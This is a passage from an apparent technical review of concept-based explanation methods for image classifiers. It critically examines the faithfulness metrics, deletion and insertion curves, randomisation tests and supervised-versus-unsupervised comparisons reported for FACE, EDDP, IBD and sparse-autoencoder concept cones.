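Completeness also compares overall accuracies, not individual answers. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of the images may agree on only 80% of them if they make their mistakes on different images. Explaining a network's mistakes as well as its successes requires comparing the reconstruction's output with the network's for each image.

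### How FACE changes NMF

Bhusal and colleagues build this comparison into the search for concepts. Their method, FACE, minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U and W non-negative.

Here p and q are the network's class probabilities for the original and reconstructed activations, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), is zero only when p and q are equal. In the example with two channels, p is (0.88, 0.12). The reconstruction (10, 0) gives q = (0.12, 0.88) and a divergence of 1.52, while (0, 1) gives a divergence of zero. The weight λ controls how much the method increases reconstruction error to preserve the class probabilities.

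Like CRAFT, FACE works on crops from one class at a time and finds 25 concepts. The standard update rules for NMF don't apply to the new term, so FACE uses gradient descent and resets negative entries to zero after each step. It is initialized with NNDSVD, which derives non-negative directions from a singular value decomposition.

Bhusal and colleagues describe the method as having a faithfulness guarantee. They rely on Pinsker's inequality,

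Σ |p_k − q_k| ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ q)),

which limits how far the probabilities can move when the divergence is small. The inequality is correct, but it concerns only the output. The layer's own channels have a divergence of zero, and they may still be hard to interpret.

The experiments used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (photographs of everyday objects) and 4,000 portraits from CelebA, which the networks classified as showing black hair, blond hair, grey hair or a hat. The networks had classified all of these images correctly, so the results don't cover misclassified images. The table gives the KL divergence, where lower is better.

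| Dataset and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE preserves the probabilities best in every row, usually by a wide margin. Its reconstruction error is higher than ICE's throughout, which is an expected trade-off.

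### Whether the KL term causes the improvement

It is much less clear that the new term produces these gains. Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO in their experiments on the number of concepts. With a divergence of about 0.2, the term adds roughly 0.000002 to the loss. The reconstruction error for ResNet-34 on ImageNet is about 0.5, even when averaged over every entry of the matrix.

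A separate experiment on 10,000 ImageNet images confirms that such a small weight has no visible effect. The mean divergence was 0.302 for every tested λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. It rose at larger values, to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 100,000, although a heavier penalty on the divergence should lower it. The optimisation evidently fails at those settings. The experiment used the same network and number of concepts as the first row of the table, but the divergence never fell to the 0.220 reported there.

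The starting point matters far more. For the class "golf", FACE had a divergence of 1.49 with random starting values and 0.09 with NNDSVD. Much of its advantage on ImageNet and COCO may therefore come from the starting point and the optimiser. But when Bhusal and colleagues replaced the KL term with a penalty on differences in the raw class scores, the divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the term has some influence. The evidence for the term is stronger on CelebA, where they used λ = 100,000 and the divergence was at most about a fifth of CRAFT's.

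### Deletion and insertion curves

If a ranking of concepts is faithful to the network, removing the top concepts should damage the classification most. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, argues that methods for estimating the importance of concepts implicitly use attribution methods, the techniques behind ordinary heat maps. The usual tests of faithfulness were also developed for heat maps and are applied to concepts instead of pixels.

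For concept deletion, one sets the codes of the k most important concepts to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the accuracy Acc_k. Bhusal and colleagues then compute

C-Del = [Σ_(k=1…r) (Acc_0 − Acc_k)] / (r + 1),

where r is the number of concepts. Concept insertion starts with all codes at zero and restores the concepts in order of importance. Its score, C-Ins, is the area under the accuracy curve divided by r. Higher is better for both.

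Suppose there are three concepts, with these accuracies.

| Number of concepts removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Insertion | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

C-Del is (0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.575. Joining the insertion points with straight lines gives an area of 0.35 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.1, so C-Ins is 0.70.

The next table gives C-Del and, after the slash, C-Ins for the same experiments.

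| Dataset and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.484 / 0.908 | 0.752 / 0.932 | 0.891 / 0.969 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.346 / 0.916 | 0.646 / 0.886 | 0.882 / 0.974 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.632 / 0.883 | 0.691 / 0.861 | 0.894 / 0.971 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.485 / 0.906 | 0.571 / 0.764 | 0.905 / 0.974 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.365 / 0.910 | 0.604 / 0.953 | 0.635 / 0.971 |
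| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.385 / 0.858 | 0.592 / 0.960 | 0.649 / 0.978 |

The deletion scores are easier to read as numbers of concepts. If accuracy stayed at 100% and then dropped straight to zero, the first row would mean that the drop came after removing about 12 of ICE's 25 concepts, 5 of CRAFT's and 2 of FACE's.

ACE, which clusters image segments, scored 0.691 on C-Ins and 0.510 on C-Del with ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues call its scores substantially lower than those of the NMF methods, but its C-Del is slightly higher than ICE's.

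C-Del also depends on how well the reconstruction preserves the network's answers before anything is deleted. If Acc_0 is 0.4, as it is for CRAFT on trains, C-Del can't exceed 0.4 × 25/26, or about 0.38, however good the ranking is. FACE may therefore lead in deletion partly because its reconstruction preserves more of the network's answers.

### High scores from a single concept

An uninformative explanation can get nearly perfect scores on both curves. Suppose one of 25 directions is the average activation of a class, such as golf, and the others are negligible. The explanation then shows only that a picture of golf resembles other pictures of golf. But deleting that direction removes nearly everything, so the accuracy falls at once, and restoring it brings nearly everything back, which gives a C-Del of 0.96 and a C-Ins of 0.98.

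FACE's results come close to this pattern. Bhusal and colleagues also report a Gini index, which for 25 concepts ranges from 0, when all are equally important, to 0.96, when one has all the importance. They treat a high value as a sign of simplicity. For ResNet-34 on COCO, FACE's index is 0.947, so a single concept must have, on average, at least 84% of the total importance. The importance values are Sobol indices, which exaggerate the lead of the strongest concept. Even so, an explanation with nearly all the importance on one concept gives little more detail than the class name.

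The starting point may also contribute. NNDSVD's first direction is the leading singular vector of the activations, which usually lies close to their average when the data are non-negative. In the experiment on "golf", changing from random starting values to NNDSVD raised the Gini index from 0.68 to 0.95 and C-Del from 0.39 to 0.92. Bhusal and colleagues read this as an improvement in the explanations, but a direction close to the class average would have the same effect on both scores.

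The same doubt applies to some of Bhusal and colleagues' example images. For grey hair, CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features, so they conclude that the network relies on the face. That could be true, since grey hair and an older face usually occur together, but a direction close to the average of all these portraits might also highlight the face. Changing only the hair colour in the photographs would test the claim more directly. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts, and they list this as a limitation.

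### Unnatural activations

Deleting a concept can create an activation that no real image would produce. If the network's output then changes, the cause may be the missing concept or the unusual activation. A last layer that only computes weighted sums responds predictably to such activations, but when the concept is deleted further from the output, the layers that follow can respond in ways that have little to do with how they process real images.

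Problems can occur even at the last layer, where deleting every concept leaves a zero activation and scores that consist only of the constants for each class. The network then predicts the same class for every image, so accuracy on images of that class returns to 100% even though no concepts are left. This affects one of CelebA's four classes. If accuracy on that class never fell during deletion, the average C-Del could not exceed about 0.72. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the low deletion scores on CelebA to networks that rely on fewer features, but the constants could explain part of the result.

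For EDDP, Doumanoglou and colleagues change a concept to a realistic amount instead of zero. They take the target from other feature vectors, such as the average reading among patches with or without the concept. If w·ŝ = 1, the new feature vector is

x′ = x + (v_target − v) ŝ,

where v is the current reading and ŝ the encoding direction. The reading then equals the target exactly. The amount is realistic for that concept, though its combination with everything else in the image may not be.

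In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a photograph as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the road with the encoding of a building changed the prediction to "apartment building" with 22% confidence. Replacing the building with an airplane instead changed it to "runway" with 57% confidence. Both changes make sense, and the second suggests that the network combines the airplane with the remaining road. But one photograph doesn't show how often such edits work, and a user would also want to know about edits that left the prediction unchanged or led to an unrelated class.

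### Randomising the network

An explanation that would be the same for any network can't explain a particular one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. Some kinds of heat map barely changed, so they mostly reflected the image. The researchers also trained a network on randomly assigned labels and checked whether its heat maps differed from those of one trained on the correct labels.

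For concept explanations, one can compare the order of importance with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the change in concept i's rank. Suppose wall, sofa, table and lamp rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for "living room", and 3, 1, 4 and 2 after randomisation. The squared changes add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. The old order tells one nothing about the new one, as it should be.

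Which layers to randomise depends on the claim being tested. Randomising only the layers after the feature vectors, while keeping the same images, can change the importance of concepts from PCA, NMF and UIBE but not their directions, because these methods find directions without using the later layers. With FACE and EDDP, the directions should change too, because both methods use the network's output to find them. For FACE, this would be a simple test of whether the KL term has any effect.

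Randomising the earlier layers changes the feature space. Channel 12 of the new network has no relation to channel 12 of the old one, so cosine similarities between the two sets of directions mean little. Comparing the masks on the same images is better, though some similarity is still normal because even random filters respond differently to red and green.

Randomisation can expose a bad method, but it can't establish that an explanation is right. A method that returned a random list of concepts on every run would also give a different explanation whenever the network changed. The test therefore also needs repeated runs on the unchanged network to measure how much the explanation varies by itself.

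### Average influence in EDDP

Doumanoglou and colleagues also measure whether the network's output responds to the directions they find. They use RCAV, which pushes feature vectors along a concept's encoding direction and counts how consistently the probability of a class rises or falls. With S_(i,k) as the score for direction i and class k, on a scale from −1 to 1, the average influence of a basis is

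𝓘¹ = mean over i and k of |S_(i,k)|.

The table gives the results with as many directions as channels.

| Network | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| VGG-16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A score of 0.74 means that the probability of a class moves in its more common direction for 87% of the images on average. In ResNet-18, the ranking by influence is nearly the reverse of the ranking by interpretability. PCA has the least interpretable directions and the most influence, followed by the channels and then EDDP. In VGG-16, EDDP has the most influence.

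Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that interpretability and influence are somewhat negatively correlated. They suggest this is because a less interpretable direction may mix several concepts and so affect many classes, while a more interpretable one affects only a few.

The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the way 𝓘¹ works. Suppose a direction raises the network's score for "beach" and leaves the scores for all other classes unchanged. The probability of "beach" then rises in every image, and the probability of every other class falls because the probabilities must add up to 1. Every class's influence score is therefore 1 or −1, so the direction has the highest possible average influence even though it changes the network's score for only one class.

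By this measure, a concept that several similar classes share can appear less influential than one that belongs to a single class. If grass raises the class scores for "park" and "golf course" by similar amounts, the probability of "park" may rise in some images and fall in others, so the grass direction's score for "park" may be close to zero.

The evidence for a trade-off is also weak. In ResNet-50, EDDP-U's detectors are much more precise than the channels, yet their average influence is the same. In EfficientNet and Inception-v3, the averages for the four bases differ by only 0.01. Because the bases differ in many respects, comparing the IoU and influence of individual directions within one basis would be a better test.

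Average influence isn't a measure of faithfulness either, because it doesn't compare an explanation with what the network does. If a network doesn't use the colour of cars, a faithful explanation should give colour no importance, and the direction for colour should have little influence. Adding such directions to a basis would lower 𝓘¹ even though it would make the basis more informative. The measure also doesn't account for the size of each change.

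### Directions with a significant effect

Doumanoglou and colleagues also count the directions whose influence on at least one class is significantly greater than that of random directions. The table shows results for EDDP without uncertainty region alignment, with unconstrained alignment (EDDP-U), and with constrained alignment (EDDP-C). The figure after the slash is the number of significant direction-class pairs.

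| Network and basis size | No alignment | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 448 | 291 / 2,104 | 264 / 1,565 | 304 / 1,692 |
| EfficientNet, 1,120 | 93 / 216 | 107 / 243 | 673 / 1,484 |
| ResNet-50, 1,792 | 370 / 548 | 393 / 570 | 1,353 / 3,913 |

With EDDP-C, the number of significant directions is about seven times as high in EfficientNet and nearly four times as high in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18 it barely rises, and the number of significant pairs falls by a fifth. The increases may not be due entirely to the constrained alignment loss, because EDDP-C also includes the loss that keeps each detector at right angles to the encoding directions of other concepts. That loss changes the directions along which RCAV pushes the feature vectors.

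These results are evidence against a general trade-off with interpretability. In EfficientNet and ResNet-50, EDDP-C's mean precision is about the same as without alignment. Its S2 is slightly higher in EfficientNet and clearly higher in ResNet-50. However, its S1 in ResNet-50 falls from 157.5 to 113.9.

In EfficientNet, EDDP-U and EDDP-C each have 1,120 directions and an average influence (𝓘¹) of 0.94, but 107 directions are significant in EDDP-U and 673 in EDDP-C. More than 90% of EDDP-U's directions therefore don't affect any class clearly more than random directions do. Random directions must get high scores in this network too, so an average of 0.94 is weak evidence that a basis contains anything the network uses.

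## Supervised and unsupervised bases compared on the same network

Directions learned from labels in the same layer are a more demanding standard for an unsupervised basis than random directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared each of UIBE and EDDP with the supervised method IBD in this way. The outcome depends a good deal on which concepts they included and on whether a score rewards several detectors for one concept.

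### UIBE against IBD

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested UIBE on the last convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They trained IBD's classifiers for 660 objects and parts and compared them with 512 UIBE directions and the layer's 512 channels. UIBE had learned its directions from Broden images of every kind, but for this comparison the researchers named the directions and channels using only objects and parts.

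In both networks, UIBE had a much higher S1, the sum of the detectors' IoUs, than IBD. IBD had a much higher S2, which counts only the best detector for each label, and its lead was larger in ResNet-18. In VGG-16, even the channels had a higher S1 than IBD.

Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute this mainly to duplicates. IBD has one direction per concept, so its S1 and S2 are always equal. In an unsupervised basis, several detectors can have the same label, and S1 counts them all. Suppose IBD detects buildings with an IoU of 0.40 and doorknobs with an IoU of 0.02, while an unsupervised basis has two building detectors with IoUs of 0.30 and 0.25. IBD scores 0.42 on both measures. The unsupervised basis has an S1 of 0.55 and an S2 of 0.30.

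UIBE scored higher than IBD on S1 even though IBD had more directions (660, against 512 for UIBE). S1 is the number of directions times the mean IoU, so UIBE's mean IoU must have been more than 1.29 times IBD's. This doesn't show that UIBE detects the same concepts better, because each UIBE detector gets the label that fits it best, while IBD needs a detector for every concept on the list, including rare ones and ones too small for the grid.

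IBD's thresholds may also have lowered its score. Its classifiers train on 20 negatives per positive, but many objects are far rarer than that in Broden, so the detectors may fire too often on complete images, whereas a channel fires at only its top 0.5% of positions. This difference could help explain why channels scored higher than classifiers trained on labels, though the researchers didn't test it.

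The S2 comparison is biased in the other direction. IBD could score on 660 labels and UIBE on at most 512. Some UIBE directions also respond to scenes or textures, but they could only be labeled as an object or part, which they matched poorly.

### EDDP against IBD

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the concepts for the EDDP comparison differently, training IBD's classifiers only for the labels that Network Dissection had assigned to 512 EDDP-C detectors in ResNet-18. They also tried two changes to EDDP. One merges all detectors with the same label into one that fires whenever any of them does. The other keeps EDDP's directions but uses labels to find the thresholds with the best F1.

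| Measure | IBD | EDDP-C | EDDP-C, merged | EDDP-C, supervised thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Mean IoU | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | – |
| S1 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 30.8 | – |
| S2 | 54.7 | 37.0 | 30.8 | – |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.86 | – | – |
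| Redundancy | 3.08 | 1.28 | – | – |

The largest difference is in recall. IBD's detectors find three times as much of their concepts as EDDP's do, with similar precision. Dividing IBD's S1 by its mean IoU gives about 270 detectors, so its redundancy of 3.08 means that the average IBD detector fires at about 1.1% of positions, compared with 0.25% for EDDP.

EDDP's recall is low partly because of its objective. Of the 269 labels that its detectors match with an IoU above 0.04, 165 are scenes, and a scene label applies to every position in an image. A patch of wall in a bedroom should therefore activate detectors for both "wall" and "bedroom", but the sparsity loss favours activating only one.

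Supervised thresholds more than double EDDP's recall but lower its precision to 0.60. Its average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, stays at 0.47, well below IBD's 0.77. Better thresholds wouldn't close this gap, because IBD's directions themselves separate the labelled concepts better.

The high precision values need some caution. For a single detector, IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), which is a convex function of F1. IBD's mean F1 of 0.68 therefore implies a mean IoU of at least 0.52 on the same data, but its reported mean IoU is only 0.20. For EDDP, the implied minimum is 0.17 and the reported value is 0.10. The two kinds of measure must therefore come from different sets of positions or different versions of the masks.

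Enlarging coarse masks to the size of the image lowers the IoU of both methods. IBD loses more, possibly because the images used for IoU contain a larger share of positions without the concept, which allows more false positives. A detector with a recall of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.20 has a precision of 0.23. A user who overlays one of these masks on an ordinary photograph shouldn't expect 84% of the highlighted area to be correct.

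### What merging the detectors reveals

Merging detectors with the same label raises EDDP's recall from 0.20 to 0.35, and Doumanoglou and colleagues rightly conclude that these detectors capture different parts of the data. But many of them don't divide their concept cleanly. If they did, for example with one detector for blue sky and another for cloudy sky, the merged detector's IoU would be close to the sum of the separate IoUs, and S1 would stay near 50.

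Instead it falls to 30.8. This is also less than the original S2 of 37.0, which uses only the best detector for each label. So on average, the merged detector overlaps its concept less than the best single detector does. For example, suppose sky covers 100 positions.

| Detector | Positions where it fires | Correct | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Weak | 60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
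| Merged, if they never fire together | 110 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The weak detector finds some sky that the strong one misses, but it adds five false positives for each correct position. Of EDDP's 512 detectors, 105 have an IoU below 0.04 even for their best label, so some of the merged detectors probably include detectors that have little to do with the concept.

The most direct comparison is on S2, where IBD scores 54.7 and EDDP 37.0, because both sums include one detector for each label. IBD's detector has about 1.5 times the IoU of EDDP's best one. The choice of labels should favour EDDP, since it excludes every concept that matched none of EDDP's detectors. However, IBD's thresholds are learned from labels, so the difference isn't due to the directions alone.

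### Why the order on S1 changed

UIBE had a higher S1 than IBD, but EDDP had a lower one. IBD's concept list differed between the two comparisons. In the UIBE comparison, IBD had to detect 660 objects and parts, whether or not the layer represented them well. In the EDDP comparison, it had to detect about 270 concepts that an unsupervised method had already found in the layer. More than half of these were scenes, which the network had learned to recognise. A shorter list lowers S1 if nothing else changes, but IBD still had a higher S1 than EDDP because its mean IoU was twice as high.

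The unsupervised method had also changed, from UIBE to EDDP, which finds a wider range of concepts but often has a lower S1. In an earlier comparison that used all of Broden's categories, UIBE had an S1 of 60.9 on ResNet-18, above the 54.7 that IBD reached here. These figures are roughly comparable, because the channels scored almost the same in both evaluations (35.5 and 34.6). UIBE might therefore have beaten IBD again, although IBD's score would also have changed if the list had been based on UIBE's labels.

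S1 therefore doesn't give a stable ranking of supervised and unsupervised bases. On S2, IBD was ahead in both comparisons.

### Whether supervised directions have less influence

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared encoding directions. For each label, they learned a Pattern-CAV and used RCAV to compare how it and EDDP's signal vectors influence the class probabilities.

Suppose N signal vectors share a label. For each class, let p be the share of these vectors whose influence is at least as large as the Pattern-CAV's, ignoring the sign. The final score is

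𝓘² = share of label–class pairs with p < 0.05/N.

Because the score of 0.34 is below 0.5, the researchers conclude that Pattern-CAVs have less influence than signal vectors. They link this to their view that less interpretable directions tend to influence a network more.

However, 0.5 is the wrong value for comparison. p can only be 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, and 1/N already exceeds 0.05/N, so a pair counts only if p is zero. This means that the Pattern-CAV has more influence than every signal vector with the same label. If the directions differed in influence only by chance, each of the N + 1 would come first with probability 1/(N + 1).

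| Signal vectors with the label (N) | Expected score if influence is equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

EDDP's 512 vectors share about 270 labels, an average of 1.9 vectors per label. If 10% of the labels had one vector and 90% had two, the expected score under equal influence would be 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.35. A less even distribution gives a higher score. For example, if 70% of the labels had one vector and 30% had four, the average would still be 1.9, but the expected score would be 0.41.

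Ties lower these values because they count against the Pattern-CAV. They may be common, since at the last convolutional layer a direction often moves a class's probability the same way in every image, and two such directions tie at the maximum score. If each label had one signal vector and 20% of the pairs were tied, equal influence would give 0.40 instead of 0.50.

A score of 0.34 is therefore about what we would expect if Pattern-CAVs and signal vectors had equal influence. If there are many ties, it is also compatible with Pattern-CAVs having somewhat more. It doesn't support the claim that supervised directions influence the network less, or the wider claim that interpretability reduces influence. The 0.05 in the formula doesn't make this a significance test either, because a vector can easily beat one or two others by chance. Comparing each Pattern-CAV with one randomly chosen signal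 vector for its label, and counting ties as half, would make 0.5 the right benchmark.

### A watermark found with and without labels

In a small experiment on correcting a network, the supervised and unsupervised directions were almost identical. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers to distinguish pictures of chess bishops, knights and rooks. They added the word "rook" as a watermark in the top left corner of half the rook images. The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly but only 34% of watermarked ones, because it called every watermarked piece a rook.

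With six directions, EDDP found a watermark detector with an IoU of 0.85. The researchers knew which images had the watermark, so they could also calculate its Pattern-CAV. The cosine similarity between the Pattern-CAV and EDDP's signal vector was 0.99.

They then removed the watermark's component from the feature vectors wherever the detector fired, without retraining the network. Accuracy on watermarked images rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one point. Moving the features along the detector's direction instead did not improve accuracy, and neither did moving them along nine of ten random directions. The tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. Correction therefore worked best with the encoding direction, which EDDP found without labels in this case.

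A watermark is an unusually easy concept to extract because it has the same appearance and position in every image and the network relies on it heavily. Cars and chairs vary much more, so the network may not encode each of them along a single direction that both approaches could find.

### One direction or several

IBD gives each concept one direction, which Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest may be a limitation. However, a single direction with a threshold can detect a concept even when its examples vary a great deal. Suppose nearby cars have the feature vector (4, 0), distant cars (0, 4) and road (0, 0). The direction (1, 1) with a threshold of 2 detects both kinds of car and excludes the road.

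If the images also contain trucks with the vector (3, 3), no single linear detector can separate the cars from the road and the trucks. The point (2, 2) lies halfway between the two kinds of car, so it must be on the same side of a flat boundary as the cars. But it also lies on the line from road to truck, so it must be on the other side too. Two detectors with a threshold of 2 are enough, one using the direction (1, −1) for nearby cars and the other using (−1, 1) for distant cars. Whether a concept needs several detectors depends on what else the layer represents and how much the concept varies.

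Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that the assumption of one vector per concept often fails in networks. A concept may have sub-concepts, such as nearby and distant cars, and different concepts, such as buses and trucks, may overlap. They report that a single vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 images can average out the smaller sub-concepts.

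Their alternative is to learn a separate vector, a local concept embedding (LoCE), for every image. Training is similar to Net2Vec's, except that it uses the concept's outline from only one image. The researchers then study the distribution of vectors across many images, using a mixture of Gaussians or hierarchical clustering to look for sub-concepts and treating isolated vectors as possible outliers.

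Mikriukov and colleagues applied LoCEs to six networks, including vision transformers, and three datasets. In an early layer of DETR, an object detector that uses a transformer, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks partly overlapped. They report that LoCEs segment concepts about as well as methods that use one vector for the whole dataset, but do somewhat worse when applied to other images.

Clusters of LoCEs are only indirect evidence of sub-concepts, because each LoCE separates the concept from the background of its own image. Suppose every car has the feature vector (4, 4), and some cars stand on a road with the vector (1, 4) and others on grass with the vector (4, 1). The difference between car and background is (3, 0) on the road and (0, 3) on the grass. The LoCEs would therefore form two clusters even though all the cars are identical. The single direction (1, 1) would detect the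 cars in both settings.

Mikriukov and colleagues see this sensitivity as useful for finding background bias, but it makes the clusters harder to interpret. Learning a vector for each object instead of each image would avoid mixing sub-concepts that appear together. They decided against this because it needs more detailed labels and requires changing the images to avoid distorting the background.

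A single image may also not determine a unique vector. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 positions, so in a layer with 512 channels many different sets of weights can produce the same mask. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is simple enough to avoid overfitting, but even if the mask is good, some of the variation among LoCEs could come from the training procedure. Repeating the training from different starting values would show how much.

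Multi-dimensional concept discovery, which Vielhaben and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the single direction in another way. It uses subspace clustering, so a concept can occupy a plane or a space with more dimensions. If q_1 and q_2 are directions of length 1 at right angles that span a concept's plane, one can measure the concept's strength in a feature vector x as

√((q_1·x)² + (q_2·x)²).

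A plane suits a concept that varies continuously, such as a wheel seen from different angles, because all the intermediate views can lie in it. It doesn't replace separate detectors. In the truck example, the plane containing both kinds of car is the whole layer. The strength would be 4 for each car and 4.24 for a truck, so any threshold that accepts the cars would also accept the truck. Doumanoglou and colleagues name this method as an alternative to their assumption of one direction pair per concept, but they didn't compare it with EDDP.

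### Supervised directions in the cone of a sparse autoencoder

If a supervised direction combines several narrower ones, requiring a single unsupervised direction to match it is too strict a test. Rocchi and colleagues therefore allow non-negative combinations of a sparse autoencoder's directions. The set of all such combinations is the autoencoder's concept cone. They view supervised and unsupervised methods as different ways of selecting a cone in the feature space.

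For each supervised direction v, they look for the closest combination v̂ in the autoencoder's cone, with a penalty on the sum of the weights so that few directions are needed. Coverage compares the squared lengths over all concepts:

coverage = Σ ‖v̂‖² / Σ ‖v‖².

The supervised directions come from concept bottleneck models. Of the three networks in the study, only ResNet-50 is convolutional, so the results for ViT and DINOv2 may not apply to convolutional layers. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones with random weights. R² measures how well the autoencoder's codes predict the supervised concept scores. The last column averages each direction's best correlation with a supervised concept, in direction and in activity.

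| Network and dataset | Coverage, trained / random | R², trained / random | Individual match, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
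| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

The random autoencoders have much higher coverage in every row. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders' lack of learned structure, and Wendel's theorem helps explain why. These autoencoders have twice as many directions as the feature space has dimensions. The theorem implies that the cone generated by a random set of that size has an even chance of containing every direction. With a larger set, this is almost certain. Such a cone contains the supervised directions whatever they represent, and only the penalty on the weights keeps coverage below 1.

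Low coverage is also hard to interpret, because a concept bottleneck model's directions are decoding directions, while those an autoencoder adds together are encoding directions. In the example with sky and brightness, the encoding directions were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the correct sky detector was (1, −1). Even without the penalty, an autoencoder that recovered both encoding directions perfectly could approximate this detector only as (1, 0), so its coverage for sky would be 0.5.

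R² avoids this mismatch because it compares the codes with the concept scores. On ImageNet, the trained autoencoders' codes contain far more information about the supervised concepts than the random codes do. On CUB's bird photographs, even the random codes predict the scores well, so a high R² there is weaker evidence. The individual matches are poor throughout, though directions for unlabelled concepts lower the match scores.

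The type of autoencoder also affects the result. For ResNet-50 on CUB, coverage was 0.73 with a standard sparse autoencoder, 0.54 with the archetypal version and 0.25 with TopK. The archetypal version, though, agreed slightly better with the supervised model on which concepts were most active in each image. Within ResNet-50, the codes predicted the supervised concepts best in the last block of layers. Testing the cones against Pattern-CAVs, which are encoding directions, would measure more fairly how many labelled concepts an autoencoder recovers.
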